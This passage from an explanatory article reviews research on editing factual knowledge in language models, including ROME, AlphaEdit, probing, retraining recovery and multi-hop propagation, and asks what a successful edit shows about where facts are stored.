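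Editing the lookup MLPs had a clearer advantage when Guo and colleagues gave 16 or 64 individual athletes a false sport. Only edits to those layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions. To check whether the true sports were still in the model, they retrained it on the correct sports of half of these athletes and tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport reveals little about another's, so any recovery suggests the original knowledge had survived. Retraining recovered up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Here too, the simple baselines of training the whole model, all the MLPs or random components were competitive with the lookup MLPs.

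Probes gave similar results. After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe could still read the true sport from early layers almost perfectly. Edits to the lookup MLPs made the true sport hardest for the probe to recover, although some baselines worked about as well in Gemma-2-9B.

In one variation, Guo and colleagues only set some weights to zero instead of adjusting them, which leaves much less freedom to override a stored fact by writing a stronger one. The model forgot basketball in the original format whichever method had selected the weights, but it forgot in the multiple-choice format too only when the zeroed weights were in the lookup MLPs.

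These results confirm that early MLP layers are a good place to change athletes' sports in models other than Pythia. The evidence is weaker for other facts. On CounterFact, the answers were too varied to use a probe, so Guo and colleagues chose the lookup layers by path patching. Edits to those layers carried over to multiple-choice questions better than other edits did, but retraining recovered no more than 7% after any kind of edit, so that test didn't distinguish between the methods.

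The results also don't show that the sports are stored only in those layers. Later parts of the network that read the sport depend on what the early layers pass on. Changing the early layers could therefore disrupt the answer however the question is asked, even if other layers held part of the fact, as Hochman and colleagues' explanation would predict.

### Whether edits reach implied facts

If a model has really replaced a fact, its answers that depend on that fact should change too. For example, if someone becomes a citizen of Japan, the model should give a new answer for the head of state of that person's country. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested questions like this in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, without letting the models write out the intermediate step. After fine-tuning, the models stated the new fact 97–100% of the time but answered only about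 30% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 51–54% for their original facts.

AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that writes facts into early MLP layers at the entity's name, did much better, at 46–53%. This is some of the best evidence that locating a fact first helps, although the two methods differ in more than location. However, AlphaEdit's accuracy was only 2–12% when the prompt implied the entity in the edited fact without naming it. Suppose an edit makes Houston the capital of Texas. A question about "the capital of Texas" would trigger the edit, but a question about "the capital of the state containing Dallas" might still produce "Austin". The edit depends on a key that the model computes at the entity's name, which is missing from the second question.

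He and colleagues found a similar pattern with ROME in an experiment that varied only the edited layer. When the edited fact was the first step of a two-step question, GPT-J answered 28.3% of questions correctly after an edit at layer 5 and 3.3% after one at layer 20. When it was the second step, the figures were 3.9% and 10.0%. The later edits did better on these questions even though they were much worse at changing the answer to a direct question. This fits the idea that the model has to identify the intermediate entity before it can look up the second fact, and that it does this lookup after layer 5.

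Both results suggest that the model can reach the same fact from more than one place. He and colleagues tried to cover these places by writing the fact into six layers at once. Accuracy on second-step edits rose to 39.8%, but the neighbourhood score fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, meaning the model now gave the new answer for many entities it didn't apply to.

Shi had more success by changing what the edit writes. The method trains a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" so that its internal vector resembles the one the original model produces when it reads "Japan". The three edited models then answered 62–71% of the two-step questions, more than they had answered using their original facts. This is a strong result for an editing method, but it makes propagation a poor test of storage, because an edit that spreads to implied facts better than the model's original knowledge did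 has evidently done more than replace that knowledge in its old location.

### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit proves that changing certain weights is enough to change the answer, so later parts of the model must use what those weights produce. For ROME, this supports the view that the last token of a name is an important place for recall. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the original fact was stored in those weights, that it was stored only there, or that the edit erased it.

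An edit supports a claim about where a fact is stored only if it works better there than at other locations, and on more than the prompt used to make it. ROME's success at layer 6 of GPT-J would be much stronger evidence if the method had failed at layer 21. Removing a fact is more informative than replacing it, if researchers then check for the old answer with new question formats, probes and retraining. By these standards, Guo and colleagues' work on athletes' sports is still the best evidence, though even their results were often close to those from training the whole model.

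One reader of the athlete study suggested a finer test. A researcher could retrain only MLP layers 2 to 6 of Pythia to change one athlete's sport, with a penalty for changing the weights more than necessary, and repeat this for many athletes to see which weights change. But training might leave the old fact in place and cancel it elsewhere. If layer 3 adds 2 points to the score for "basketball", the solution with the lowest penalty might be for layer 4 to subtract them. The largest weight changes would then be in a layer that never stored the fact. Measuring how much each layer adds to the old answer's score before and after the edit would help to show whether training erased the fact or cancelled it.
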